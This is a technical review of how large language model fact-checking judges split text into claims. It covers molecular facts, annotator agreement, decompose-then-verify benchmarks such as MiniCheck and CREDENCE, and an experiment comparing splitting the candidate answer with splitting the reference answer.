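### Claims too small to check

A very small claim can lose the context needed to tell whether it is true. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, give the example of a generated biography that credits the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the splitter shortens this to "Ann Jansson won a medal", an article about a different Ann Jansson can support it, and the judge accepts a false statement about the footballer.

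Their remedy is a "molecular fact", which contains enough context to identify the people and events involved and as little else as possible. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is enough to identify her, and few articles would support a claim that also gave her birth date and club. Formally, E(m) is the set of documents that fully support version m of a claim. Among the versions that keep the original meaning, the best is the one with the largest E(m). In practice, GPT-4 Turbo identifies the subject, uses its own knowledge to check whether other people share the name, and adds a distinguishing detail such as a profession.

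Gunjal and Durrett compared three ways of writing claims, using 726 claims from biographies of people with shared names. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on the right person's article. Accuracy was 68.7% for atomic claims, 74.7% for molecular facts and 76.2% for a simpler prompt that asked the model to add context. But molecular facts did best on the claims that annotators had marked unsupported, with 38.8% correct, compared with 33.6% for the simpler prompt and 22.4% for atomic claims. In a hand check of 25 claims, the simpler prompt added unnecessary detail to 56%, compared with 24% for molecular facts.

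Unnecessary detail can make a true claim fail. "The album was released in 2018" might become "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018". The longer version fails if the evidence confirms the year but doesn't mention that the album is a compilation. In a separate experiment, Gunjal and Durrett generated evidence that omitted one such detail. Between 1.7% and 9.6% of claims failed because of needless additions, depending on the prompt. The rate would presumably be lower with ordinary evidence, since this evidence was designed to cause failures.

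Missing context isn't always visible in the claim. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a podcast episode about electric vehicles in which John Smith defends government regulation. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" seems complete, but a search might find Smith opposing regulation of healthcare or AI, and the judge would then call the claim false. So they write a fuller version of each claim, search for evidence for each version separately, and see whether the verdict changes, rather than asking people whether the claim has enough context. With Google Search, the verdict changed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and for 12 to 13% of the other methods' claims. All four methods already try to supply context, so much of the problem remains, although some of the changes may have come from the searches finding different pages.

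Claimify puts inferred context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". It extracts nothing from a sentence whose ambiguity it can't resolve. For example, a sentence saying that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B could mean both advances at both companies or one at each. Skipping such sentences avoids guessing, but leaves any errors in them unchecked.

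Another approach is to keep the claims small and supply the context during checking. In one experiment in *The Warrant Gap* (2026), the model verifies each atomic fact a second time with the full original claim included. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger use qualifiers, which serve a similar purpose. They discuss a statement that France had 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. A judge given only the population figure could check it against the wrong year or territory, while one wrong modifier would make a single long claim fail completely. With qualifiers, the judge receives the whole statement and can mark only the year as wrong.

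### How far the splitter moves the score

Wanner and colleagues measured the effect of splitting on FActScore directly. They took existing biographies of 500 people by each of 12 language models, kept the checking procedure fixed, and changed only the splitter. Four of their methods show the range:

| Splitter | Claims per biography | Claims the original sentence supports | DecompScore | FActScore |
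|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from the WiCE dataset | 20.2 | 98.1% | 20.0 | 33.0% |
| Prompt from *FActScore* | 32.6 | 97.2% | 31.7 | 35.3% |
| Prompt with examples based on Bertrand Russell's logic | 43.5 | 96.0% | 42.3 | 33.0% |
| Grammatical parser, with a model tidying the output | 33.2 | 86.0% | 29.2 | 24.1% |

The prompted splitters gave similar averages even though one produced more than twice as many claims as another. The parser gave a much lower average, partly because it invented claims such as "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights. GPT-4's biographies ranked first with every prompted splitter but third with the parser, behind those of ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B.

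An average over thousands of biographies can stay steady while the scores for individual texts rise or fall, as the library sentence's score does. The average for GPT-4's biographies alone ranged from 51% to 56% across the prompted splitters.

Wanner and colleagues measure splitting quality with DecompScore, the average number of claims per passage that the original sentence supports. It rewards a splitter for producing many small, faithful claims. The Russell-based prompt, which aims for claims about one property of one thing or one relation between two things, scored highest. But more claims aren't always better, and Wanner and colleagues say they don't know the ideal number for a passage. Huang points out that a splitter could raise its score by paraphrasing. "The library closed" and "The library shut its doors" would earn two points, with no deduction for leaving out the date.

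Huang replaces the count with three measures. Completeness is the probability that the combined claims support the original text, and correctness is the share of claims that the original supports. Semantic entropy groups claims when either implies the other, then computes −Σ P log P, where P is the share of claims in each group. Four distinct claims score log 4, or about 1.39, and four paraphrases of one claim score 0. "California exists" does not form a separate group, because the claim about California's ban already implies it. Huang trained the scoring model on splits that another language model, Qwen 3, had produced, so the measures may partly reflect how Qwen 3 divides text into claims.

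### Whether people split alike

Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Factcheck-Bench*, call "atomic" a subjective and ambiguous term. Their example is "Canada is a constitutional monarchy, and as such, it does not have a king", which a checker can treat as one claim or two. Canada is a constitutional monarchy and has had a king since 2022, so the sentence scores 0% as one claim and 50% as two. Splitting the sentence also removes the mistaken reasoning expressed by "as such".

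The team compared ChatGPT's splits with human ones on 277 sentences that needed checking. The number of claims differed for 66 of them (24%), with ChatGPT producing more claims on 48 and fewer on 18. On the other 211, the wording was also close, with a word overlap of 0.88. The annotators started from ChatGPT's claims and edited them, which probably drew their splits toward the model's, so 24% likely understates how often independent splits would differ. They also worked in pairs and settled their differences by discussion, so the comparison doesn't show how often two people disagreed.

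*Dissecting Atomic Facts* (Schmidt, Keim and Dennig, 2025) compares the facts that people and language models extracted from the same texts. It used 13 German administrative documents, three of which two people annotated separately. The annotation guideline had rules for pronouns, conditions and conjunctions, and seven language models received a plain-text version of it. Software paired the most similar facts from two lists, discarded weak matches, and calculated roughly what share of all the distinct facts appeared on both lists. Agreement remained highly variable between people, between models, and between people and models, despite repeated revisions of the guideline. The raters differed especially in how finely they divided conjunctions and conditions, and in whether they repeated a condition or name in every fact that depended on it.

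Three documents are too few for a precise estimate of human agreement, and the measure may exaggerate the differences between raters. For example, one rater might list "The dog was brown and very tall" as one fact, while another splits it into two. At most one pair can match, so agreement is at most 1/2 even though both lists contain the same information.

Schmidt and colleagues see the disagreement as a sign that the guideline was incomplete. They also describe a conflict that more rules may not remove. Suppose a document states that residents with a child under three can apply for a benefit online or by post. If every fact repeats both conditions, the facts become long and repetitive. If the facts omit them, one such as "Applications can be made online" appears to apply to everyone. A guideline can require either choice, but annotators then have to apply it to every condition in the document.

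People seem to agree better on narrower questions about claims. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators decide whether each sentence contained a factual claim. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44 when the annotators first practiced and 0.72 for the final labels, after they had discussed their disagreements. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), two annotators reviewed claims that a model had extracted. They agreed more on the quality of those claims (a correlation of 0.74) than on how many claims were missing (0.58).

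### Choosing the unit for measuring agreement

Studies often measure agreement between judges and humans on a fixed list of claims. In one of their tests, for example, Min and colleagues gave automatic judges facts that human experts had prepared. This is a fair test of how judges check claims, but it misses disagreement about how to split text into claims. A judge could agree with the annotators on every listed claim, yet split the library sentence differently and score it at 67% when the annotators' split gives 50%.

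Claims from the same document are also not independent. In the *FActScore* data, one sentence about Ylona Garcia's television appearances became eight facts. Annotators found no support for her appearing in *Maalaala Mo Kaya*, and marked "Maalaala Mo Kaya is a TV show" irrelevant because it mattered only if she had appeared in it. A judge that wrongly accepted her appearance would probably also accept the fact about the show, so one mistake would count as two disagreements.

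Under a standard correction from survey statistics, if each document has m claims and the outcomes within a document have a correlation of ρ, then N claims provide about as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 100 biographies of 35 claims each and a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,500 claims are equivalent to about 800 independent ones. A confidence interval that treats all 3,500 as independent would be less than half as wide as it should be. Researchers can avoid this error by resampling whole documents instead of individual claims.

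Pooling claims also gives more weight to documents with more of them. If a judge matches the annotators on 36 of 40 claims in one document and 2 of 4 in another, pooled agreement is 86%, but it falls to 70% when the two documents count equally. A splitter that divides long documents more finely would change the pooled figure even if the judge's verdicts on the content stayed the same.

Sentences are a more stable unit because the text determines where they begin and end. Each rater can split a sentence in any way and mark it unsupported if any claim fails. All three splits of the library sentence then lead to the same label. This loses some detail, since two raters would count as agreeing even if one rejected the date and the other the motive. Document scores have a similar weakness, because a judge's false passes and false fails can cancel out. Claim-level agreement is still useful for finding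 the source of an error, but reporting a sentence-level figure alongside it would show whether the judge and the annotators still agree when they split sentences separately.

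## Checking claims one at a time against evidence

After splitting a text, a system still has to decide whether each claim holds up. Researchers call the whole procedure decompose-then-verify. For the library sentence, it has four steps:

1. Split the sentence into its three claims, about the closure, its date and its motive.
2. Find evidence for each claim in the article, on Wikipedia or through a web search.
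3. Label each claim as supported or unsupported by its evidence. Some systems also allow "not enough evidence".
4. Combine the labels into a verdict on the sentence, usually with the all-must-pass rule.

Splitting claims is worth the extra work if the resulting verdicts match the gold label (the label a study treats as correct) more often than verdicts from holistic judging with the same evidence.

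Gold labels come from several sources, and only some of them can be used to measure judge–human agreement in the usual sense. In some datasets, annotators labeled each item from the same evidence that the judge sees. In others, the labels are verdicts from fact-checking sites, whose staff did their own research. A judge can disagree with such a verdict because its search failed, even if it reads the evidence as a trained annotator would. Other labels follow from how researchers constructed the items, for example by joining a true claim to a false one.

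### True parts that hide a false one

Splitting a statement into claims should help most when the statement is nearly right. A judge that finds strong evidence for two of a statement's three parts may overlook the third and accept the whole statement. Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, illustrate this with two statements from SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims. According to both, the gene variant APOE4 increases amyloid beta production and tau phosphorylation in lab-grown neurons. The first adds that this delays the degeneration of GABA neurons, and the second that it causes the degeneration. The paper gives gold labels of "support" for the first and "refute" for the second. Their judge accepted both statements when it read them whole. When it checked three claims from each, it rejected only the claim that APOE4 causes degeneration, which made both verdicts correct.

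Two of the three claims in the refuted statement are supported, so a majority vote would accept it. It would be rejected only if one refuted claim is enough to refute the whole statement. The paper describes both rules for the same experiment, so it is unclear which one produced the results. The two gold labels may also have been swapped, because APOE4 is the best-known genetic risk factor for late-onset Alzheimer's disease, which makes "causes" the more likely finding.

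The experiment covered five fact-checking datasets. A Qwen3-8B model did the splitting, and a version of it trained to compare claims with evidence did the judging. These are the accuracies:

| Dataset | Whole statement | CREDENCE splits | FActScore-style splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| PubHealth | 68.8% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| CovidFact | 69.1% | 71.2% | 49.4% |
| LIAR-PLUS | 51.1% | 67.0% | 58.3% |
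| SciFact | 54.1% | 79.9% | 75.4% |

CREDENCE's splits did better than whole statements on every dataset, but three of the gains are about two points or less. The largest gain, 26 points on SciFact, is hard to explain by the judge catching false parts it had missed in whole statements, because Tran and colleagues found conjunctions joining two or more assertions in only 12% of SciFact statements. They count 124 of the 188 statements as refuted, so a program that always answered "refute" would score 66%, well above the whole-statement judge. If one refuted claim was enough to refute a statement, splitting would have produced more "refute" verdicts, which alone could have raised accuracy.

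The LIAR-PLUS labels come from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Tran and colleagues reduced its six ratings to two, counting "half-true" as support. A half-true statement presumably contains something false, so a judge that finds the false part and rejects the statement is marked wrong. FEVER's statements are based on Wikipedia, and many contain only one claim, so there is little to gain from splitting them.

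The last column shows how much accuracy depends on the splitter. With the same judge, FActScore-style splits lowered accuracy by 9 points on FEVER and 20 on CovidFact. Tran and colleagues attribute the drop to splits that are too fine and lose details. One split dropped the number from "1,000 years", and another turned "said they thought" into a plain statement of belief.

### When the judge already has the document

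*MiniCheck* (2024) is older but tests judge–human agreement more directly, because people labeled every item by comparing it with a document that the judge also sees. It pools ten existing datasets into a benchmark with about 13,000 test items, most of them sentences written by language models. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracies on supported and unsupported items.

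GPT-4 scored 75.3% when it checked whole sentences. When the researchers split each sentence, usually into two to four claims, and required every claim to pass, it scored 75.6%. Splitting raised the cost of running the test from $107 to $212, and the researchers report that it multiplies time and cost by two to four, depending on the dataset. For seven smaller fact-checking models, splitting changed the score by between −3.3 and +1.2 points. The researchers recommend against splitting unless it clearly improves accuracy.

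One of their examples suggests why GPT-4 gained so little. In a summary of a broadcast interview, one sentence says that some airlines consider both weather and labor trouble outside their control, and that experts reject this. In the interview, the expert rejects the airlines' excuse about labor but accepts the one about weather. The sentence therefore contains four claims, and the claim that experts reject the weather excuse is false. A judge has to consider all four claims, but it can do so without writing them out as a list.

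The researchers trained small models to do this. GPT-4 wrote documents in which each claim in a sentence depended on two pieces of information, then wrote versions with one piece missing. A model could label these versions correctly only by detecting that a single claim lacked full support. The best of the trained models scored 74.7% on whole sentences and 73.3% on split ones.

An average near zero could also mean that splitting corrected some verdicts and made others wrong. The splitting prompt came from *WiCE* (2023), a dataset of Wikipedia claims. A hand check of 30 of its splits found a missing clause in about 17% and over-splitting in about 13%. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2025) examines why splitting helped in some studies and hurt in others. It found that splitting helps weaker judges more than stronger ones because it makes claims simpler, but that it also introduces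 errors, such as cutting claims too finely or removing their context. If that pattern holds, today's strongest models have less to gain from splitting than GPT-4 did, at least when they are given the evidence.

### When the judge has to search

The *MiniCheck* result applies to comparing a sentence with a given document. *MiniCheck* notes that splitting the sentence may still be needed to find that document. For example, a search for the whole library sentence might return only articles about the closure, while a separate search for the motive might find the council's budget.

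Two studies of the same dataset reached opposite results on whether splitting claims helps. *QuanTemp* (2024) contains real claims about numbers and dates, with verdicts from professional fact-checkers. Splitting each claim into sub-questions improved the verdicts of models trained for the task. The improvement was greatest on claims labeled "conflicting", which are partly correct, and the paper attributes this to better evidence for those claims.

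Chungkham, V and colleagues (2025), in *Think Right, Not More*, tried sub-questions with a general-purpose model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model reasoned through each claim ten times. The verdict came either from a majority vote or from a second model trained to pick the best line of reasoning. They measured macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "true", "false" and "conflicting":

| | Whole claim | With sub-questions |
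|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, macro-F1 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| Best line of reasoning, macro-F1 | 53.2 | 51.8 |
| Best line of reasoning, F1 on "conflicting" | 40.3 | 35.2 |

"Conflicting" claims lost the most here, although they had gained the most in the earlier study. Chungkham and colleagues attribute this to what they call reasoning drift, in which a model starts reasoning correctly but abandons that reasoning after misreading some of the evidence. For example, one claim was that Kenyans abroad sent home over 400 billion shillings in 2021. One source confirmed the figure, and another gave the equivalent in US dollars. The model treated the two amounts as a contradiction and answered "conflicting".

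That error occurred without sub-questions. The paper argues that sub-questions about side issues give the model more chances to drift, which is plausible, but it doesn't report how often drift occurred with and without them. It also suggests that ten attempts at a claim already cover its different aspects, so sub-questions add little. The overall loss is only 1.5 points, with no significance test, so the safest reading is that sub-questions didn't help this model.

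Even a well-formed claim can be misjudged because of a poor search. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, splits a long answer into atomic claims and sends up to five Google queries for each. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that SAFE agreed with human annotations less than the paper's own method, BAFE, did, and describes two mistakes SAFE made on properly split claims. SAFE rejected the claim that the actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. Several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page support the claim, and a human annotator who opened the page would have had that evidence, but SAFE received only the short snippets on the results page. SAFE also accepted the claim that the film *City of God* had received 50 Academy Award nominations, after its search returned repetitive and misleading snippets.

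### Matching evidence to each claim

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* that results are mixed because splitting a claim helps only if each sub-claim has its own evidence and a reliable label.

The researchers tested this on 399 rumors that spread on Twitter during five breaking news events, paired with news articles from within two days of each event. GPT-3.5 split the rumors into 1,169 sub-claims, and the researchers checked the splits by hand. Three doctoral students in computer science then labeled the sub-claims true, false or unverified, and marked the fewest sentences needed to justify each label. The gold labels for the whole rumors came from an existing dataset, PHEME.

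On 300 sub-claims that more than one student labeled, agreement was 0.81 on Bennett's S, which assumes chance would spread the labels evenly. With three labels, that is about 87% raw agreement. Cohen's kappa would be about 0.77 if each student used the labels in the same proportions as the whole dataset. The students agreed only moderately on which sentences to mark, so matching evidence to a claim also takes some judgment.

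Next, a Qwen3-14B model judged whether each rumor was true or false, leaving out the unverified ones. It received the evidence in different arrangements, in some cases along with the students' labels for the sub-claims:

| What the model received | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rumor, all the evidence | 0.564 | 0.607 |
| Labeled sub-claims, all the evidence repeated after each | 0.587 | 0.612 |
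| Labeled sub-claims, each with its own evidence | 0.627 | 0.656 |
| Unlabeled sub-claims, all the evidence repeated after each | 0.581 | 0.626 |
| Unlabeled sub-claims, each with its own evidence | 0.549 | 0.622 |

Macro-F1 rose by 0.0625 over the whole-rumor verdict with matched evidence, a statistically significant gain. With repeated evidence, the gain was 0.023 and was not statistically significant in the test on F1. Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting works because the evidence is matched.

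But the model also had the students' answers about every sub-claim, which a judge in real use would have to work out for itself. Without those answers, matched evidence gave a lower macro-F1 than not splitting, and only slightly higher balanced accuracy. The 0.0625 gain therefore required both matched evidence and correct labels, and people supplied both. It shows only what splitting could achieve if a judge could get both without people's help.

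Even the best score is low for a model given labels showing which sub-claims are true. One possible reason is that the two sets of labels measure different things. The students judged what the early news reports supported, while the rumor labels were made separately. The model may also have combined the sub-claims badly, since Akhter and colleagues let it weigh them freely and did not test a fixed rule for combining them.

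Two other datasets had no human labels or matched evidence for sub-claims, so the model received unlabeled sub-claims with all the evidence repeated. On 1,181 claims from MMM-Fact, which draws on 6 to 10 sources per claim, macro-F1 fell from 0.755 to 0.688. On 163 claims from COVID-Fact, it fell by 0.011, too little to distinguish from chance. This setup is the closest to ordinary use. Across the three datasets, it produced one small gain, one clear loss and one result near zero.

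Akhter and colleagues also replaced the students' labels with a model's, using a smaller test set of 240 sub-claims. With Qwen's labels, macro-F1 was 0.596 when each sub-claim had its own evidence and 0.434 when the same evidence was repeated across sub-claims. Wrong labels apparently do less damage when the relevant sentences are next to the claim, because the model can check the label against them. The smaller set has no whole-rumor score to compare with 0.596, so this result doesn't show that splitting helped.

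A second labeling model, a graph neural network, was less accurate than Qwen on sub-claims but led to nearly the same score on rumors with matched evidence (0.584). It answered "unverified" for 35% of sub-claims, against 16% for Qwen, and Akhter and colleagues argue that abstaining does less harm than a wrong answer. That seems right in general, but this model recognized only 4% of the false sub-claims, and finding false parts is the main reason to split a claim. Its rumor scores also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

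A practical system needs software to do the matching that the students did by hand. *The Warrant Gap* describes an approach that extracts passages answering who, what, when, where, why and how, then scores them again against the full claim. The rescoring helps filter out passages that fit one fragment but aren't relevant to the whole claim. It doesn't catch a passage that seems to support the claim only because an important condition is missing from the passage.

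### Splitters trained for a particular judge

Another way to reconcile the results is to suppose that judges differ in the size of claim they handle best. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measure size as log₂ of the number of facts in a claim, so one fact has size 0, two have size 1 and four have size 2. They measure a judge's confidence as the gap between the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false":

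confidence = |P(true) − P(false)|

One study built claims containing a known number of facts by joining single facts that people had labeled in the *FActScore* data into pairs, then joining the pairs. The labels of the single facts determine the gold label of a joined claim, which is true only if every fact in it is true. When the judges could retrieve evidence, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters was most confident about single facts, while a smaller T5 model trained on *FActScore* data was most confident about claims with four facts.

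Dynamic decomposition trains a small network to decide whether to split each claim in two or leave it whole. After each split, the network receives a reward equal to the judge's average confidence in the new pieces minus its confidence in the original claim. The process stops when the network leaves every remaining piece whole. This method needs no gold labels for the pieces, but it also rewards splits that make the judge more confident in a wrong verdict.

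For two-fact and four-fact claims from Perplexity AI, accuracy with the method was on average 0.12 higher than with existing splitters. For ChatGPT's claims of the same sizes, the method was less accurate than all four alternatives in five of six settings, although the judge's confidence usually rose. Lu and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's claims were too hard for the judge.

The mix of true and false claims may explain it better. Several rival splitters scored exactly 0.835 on ChatGPT's four-fact claims and 0.392 on Perplexity AI's. These identical scores probably mean that the judge rejected every claim, so accuracy equaled the share of false ones. Fine splitting makes this likely when every part must pass, because each added part is another chance for the judge to wrongly reject the claim. A method that splits less would reject fewer claims, which raises accuracy when most claims are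 true, as in the Perplexity AI set, and lowers it when most are false.

Later tests fit this explanation. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) found that dynamic decomposition produced only 1.66 claims per text on average. On long answers from Microsoft's Copilot, this method recognized 94% of the supported answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones.

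Their own splitter is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It first learned from examples by a much larger model, and then from a reward with three equal parts. One part checks the output format, and another comes from an LLM judge that grades each claim against a checklist, including whether it can be verified and whether it keeps the necessary qualifiers. The third part depends on the fact-checking judge's verdict:

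reward = 1 − (p̄ − ℓ)²

Here ℓ is the gold label, 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported, and p̄ is the geometric mean of the judge's probabilities for the claims. If a sentence is unsupported and the judge gives its three claims probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, p̄ is about 0.55 and the reward is 0.70. A split that exposed the false claim more clearly, lowering its probability to 0.02, would raise the reward to 0.94.

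The test covered joined facts from Lu and colleagues' data and longer answers that annotators had labeled. Averaged over six settings, balanced accuracy was 71.4% with the trained splitter, 69.6% with a prompt from VeriScore and 64.3% with the *FActScore* prompt, which produced nearly three times as many claims. (The paper emphasizes macro-F1, but at least one of those figures can't be right. It gives dynamic decomposition 67.6% on the Copilot answers, where recall of 8% on one of two labels limits macro-F1 to about 56%.)

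The checklist appears to keep the splitter from adapting too closely to one judge. When Magomere and colleagues trained the splitter only on format and the judge's verdicts, it produced fewer, larger claims. Its F1 score rose from 67.5 to 72.7 on the Perplexity AI claims, which resembled its training data, but fell from 68.6 to 64.9 on FELM, a set of ChatGPT answers about world knowledge. Full training with the checklist raised the FELM score to 67.2, still below the untrained model's. With a different judge, the trained splitter had higher balanced accuracy than the untrained one in four of the six settings, so some of the training carries over. None of the main comparisons includes the same judge reading each text unsplit, so they show which splitter works best with that judge but not whether splitting helps.

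## Whether to split the answer, the reference or neither

Adding decomposition to a judge usually also changes its instructions, number of calls or evidence, which makes the effect of splitting hard to isolate. Most automatic systems split only the candidate, the answer being graded. A judge that has a reference answer could split the reference instead, or both.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) separates factual precision, how far evidence supports the claims in an answer, from factual recall, how far the answer covers the facts it should contain. Splitting the answer gives the claims to check for precision, and splitting the reference gives the facts to check for recall. FActScore's formula measures only precision, so a one-sentence biography scores 100% if the sentence is correct.

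### Four designs, one call each

A 2026 experiment separated splitting from most of the changes that usually come with it. The researcher wrote four prompts with a similar level of detail and gave each judge model the same question, reference and candidate. The judge had to reach its verdict in a single call, without searching for evidence. The prompts asked for different methods:

- Split the candidate into claims and check each one against the reference.
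- Judge holistically, considering correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, without listing claims.
- Split the reference into claims and check whether the candidate covers each one.
- Split both texts and do both checks.

All four ended with the label "supported", "partially supported" or "unsupported". The prompts gave no aggregation rule, so the judge chose the label itself.

The test used 200 questions from each of three datasets. Every question came with two candidates, which makes 400 rows per dataset, and the label followed from how the researcher had built the candidate:

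| Dataset | Questions | "Supported" candidate | Other candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Invite common misconceptions | The reference, copied | A wrong answer, usually the misconception ("unsupported") |
| ASQA | Have several readings, which one long answer covers | The reference, copied | Short answers to the first half of the sub-questions ("partially supported") |
| QAMPARI | Have a list of answers | The full list, copied | The first half of the list ("partially supported") |

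No annotator labeled these rows, so accuracy here does not measure agreement with human labels. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ran all four designs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran only the candidate-splitting and holistic designs.

### Accuracy and cost

With every design, the judges recognized 94 to 100% of the copied references. Nearly all the differences come from the other half of the rows, where these are the percentages correct:

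| Dataset | Judge | Split candidate | Holistic | Split reference | Split both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Opus 4.6 | 55.5 | 70.0 | 95.0 | 80.0 |
| ASQA | GPT-4.1 | 16.0 | 46.5 | 87.0 | 61.0 |
| ASQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 12.5 | 45.5 | 74.5 | 52.0 |
| QAMPARI | Opus 4.6 | 95.0 | 98.5 | 99.0 | 96.5 |
| QAMPARI | GPT-4.1 | 86.5 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| QAMPARI | Gemini Flash Lite | 90.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
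| TruthfulQA | Opus 4.6 | 95.0 | 94.0 | 97.0 | 96.0 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 93.0 | 87.0 | 91.5 | 93.5 |

Over all 400 ASQA rows, splitting the candidate was 7.25 points less accurate than holistic judging with Opus and 15.5 points less accurate with GPT-4.1, with Gemini in between. It also used more tokens, about 77 extra per call for Opus and 65 for GPT-4.1. Splitting the reference was 12.5 to 21.25 points more accurate than holistic judging and used 28 to 29% more tokens. With GPT-4.1, splitting the reference did better than holistic judging on 84 of the 200 questions and worse on one.

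On QAMPARI, holistic judging was almost perfectly accurate and used the fewest tokens. Splitting the reference matched its accuracy but used 63 to 69% more tokens. Splitting the candidate lowered accuracy by 1.75 points with Opus and 7 with GPT-4.1, and added more than 250 tokens per call because the judge had to write out long lists of answers.

TruthfulQA is the only one of the three datasets where splitting the candidate did at least as well as holistic judging with every judge. Splitting led by half a point with Opus and one point with GPT-4.1, but neither lead was clearly distinguishable from chance. The lead was statistically significant with Gemini and Sonnet, which both caught 6 points more of the wrong answers with splitting. The lists were short, so splitting used no extra tokens with Opus or GPT-4.1.

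### Contradictions and omissions

One ASQA question is when construction started on the Sydney Harbour Bridge. According to the reference, work on the bridge began on 28 July 1923 and work on the arch began on 26 October 1928. The incomplete candidate answer gives only the 1923 date.

A judge that splits this candidate gets one claim, that construction officially started on 28 July 1923. The reference supports it, and Opus answered "supported". Splitting the reference gives two claims, one about the bridge and one about the arch. The candidate covers only the first, and Opus answered "partially supported". Opus gave the same label when judging holistically, noting that the candidate left out the arch.

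The researcher's proposed explanation for the ASQA results is that a list of the candidate's claims exposes anything that conflicts with the reference but does not include facts the candidate left out. The judge can still notice those omissions because it also sees the reference. Opus did so for more than half of the incomplete ASQA answers, but GPT-4.1 and Gemini rarely did.

On TruthfulQA the candidate list is more useful. For a question about which side of the road you have to drive on, one candidate answer is "the right side", while the reference answer is that it depends on the country. The holistic judge labeled the candidate "partially supported". The judge that split the candidate had only one claim to check, found that the reference did not support it, and labeled it "unsupported", which matches the constructed label.

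A reference list has the opposite weakness, because it can miss false additions. If a candidate gave both bridge dates correctly but added an invented claim about where the steel came from, both reference claims would pass and nothing on the list would lead the judge to check the steel. None of the three datasets contains complete answers with false additions, so this weakness could not lower reference-splitting's scores in the experiment.

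On ASQA, judges recognized fewer incomplete answers when both texts were split than when only the reference was, although splitting both should in principle cover both weaknesses. The drop was 15 points with Opus, 26 with GPT-4.1 and 22.5 with Gemini. The only added step was listing and checking the candidate's claims. A list of supported claims may bias the judge toward "supported" even when the missing claims are listed next to it, but the longer task may also have contributed.

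### What the controls rule out

A badly worded prompt could have caused the poor ASQA results for candidate-splitting. To test this, the researcher wrote three versions of both the candidate-splitting and the holistic prompt and ran them on a small set of ASQA rows. With Opus, all three candidate-splitting versions scored 78%, while the holistic versions scored 88%, 94% and 94%. The same gap appeared with Sonnet on the two prompt pairs tested.

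Wording matters here because the original prompts differ in more than the splitting. The holistic prompt tells the judge to assess completeness and provides a field for missing points, while the original candidate-splitting prompt mentions neither. One rewritten version of the candidate-splitting prompt told the judge to focus on completeness as well as accuracy, and Opus still scored 78%, so a reminder alone was not enough. But that version's answer form still had no place to record a missing fact.

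In another control, the holistic judge used the same answer form as the candidate-splitting judge, with short notes in place of claims. The form did not explain the gap, which rules out the number and names of the fields as the cause. The control doesn't rule out an effect of asking about omissions, because the holistic judge was still told to consider completeness and could enter missing points under "unsupported claims".

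Candidate-splitting also produces longer output, which a token limit might cut off before the verdict. The researcher tested limits of 128, 256 and 512 tokens on 50 ASQA rows. Opus scored 76% at every limit when it split the candidate and 86 to 88% when it judged holistically. GPT-4.1 gained 2 points from the higher limits when splitting and 4 when judging holistically. Truncation therefore does not explain the lower scores from candidate-splitting.

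Splitting the candidate answer did not protect against a poor reference. Shortening the reference lowered accuracy on ASQA by 24 points with Opus and 20 with GPT-4.1, whether or not the judge split the answer. The labels were not updated for the shorter reference, so some of these "errors" may have been reasonable readings of it.

These controls make it fairly safe to say that the candidate-splitting prompts were worse at spotting the incomplete ASQA answers. The answers are still unrealistic, though. Every "supported" candidate is an exact copy of the reference, so a program that checked whether the two texts were identical could label every row correctly. The incomplete ASQA answers also look odd, since each is a sub-question followed by a short answer.

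### Omissions in longer texts

*AbsenceBench* (2025), which was built to test whether models notice missing material, gives better evidence that judges overlook it. The benchmark shows models an original document beside an edited copy. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that models find inserted text with an F1 of 86 to 99.5%, depending on the subject, but that scores drop by an average of 56.9% when they have to find deleted text. One explanation is that a model's attention mechanism needs text to attend to, and a gap provides none. *AbsenceBench* covers only simple deletions, though, not missing reasoning or evidence.

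Fox and colleagues, who work for an evaluation company, studied clinical notes that an AI system drafts from recorded consultations. They built pairs of notes, one clean and one with a single planted error, and asked judges to score each note against the transcript. A judge gets full credit for scoring the flawed note lower and half credit for a tie, so guessing gives 50%.

Eight designs that read the note as a whole succeeded on 79 to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact. When a fact was missing, they succeeded on only 50 to 63%, even though half of the designs explicitly asked about completeness. The results reversed when a judge extracted the facts from the transcript and checked each against the note:

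| Judge | Missing facts | Added or altered facts |
|---|---|---|
| Best whole-note design | 63.4% | 93.9% |
| Checklist of about 62 transcript facts, scored by coverage | 81.7% | 66.5% |

Splitting the transcript, which serves as the reference, makes a judge better at finding omissions but worse at finding invented content. The lower right figure shows this weakness, which the question-answering experiment could not test.

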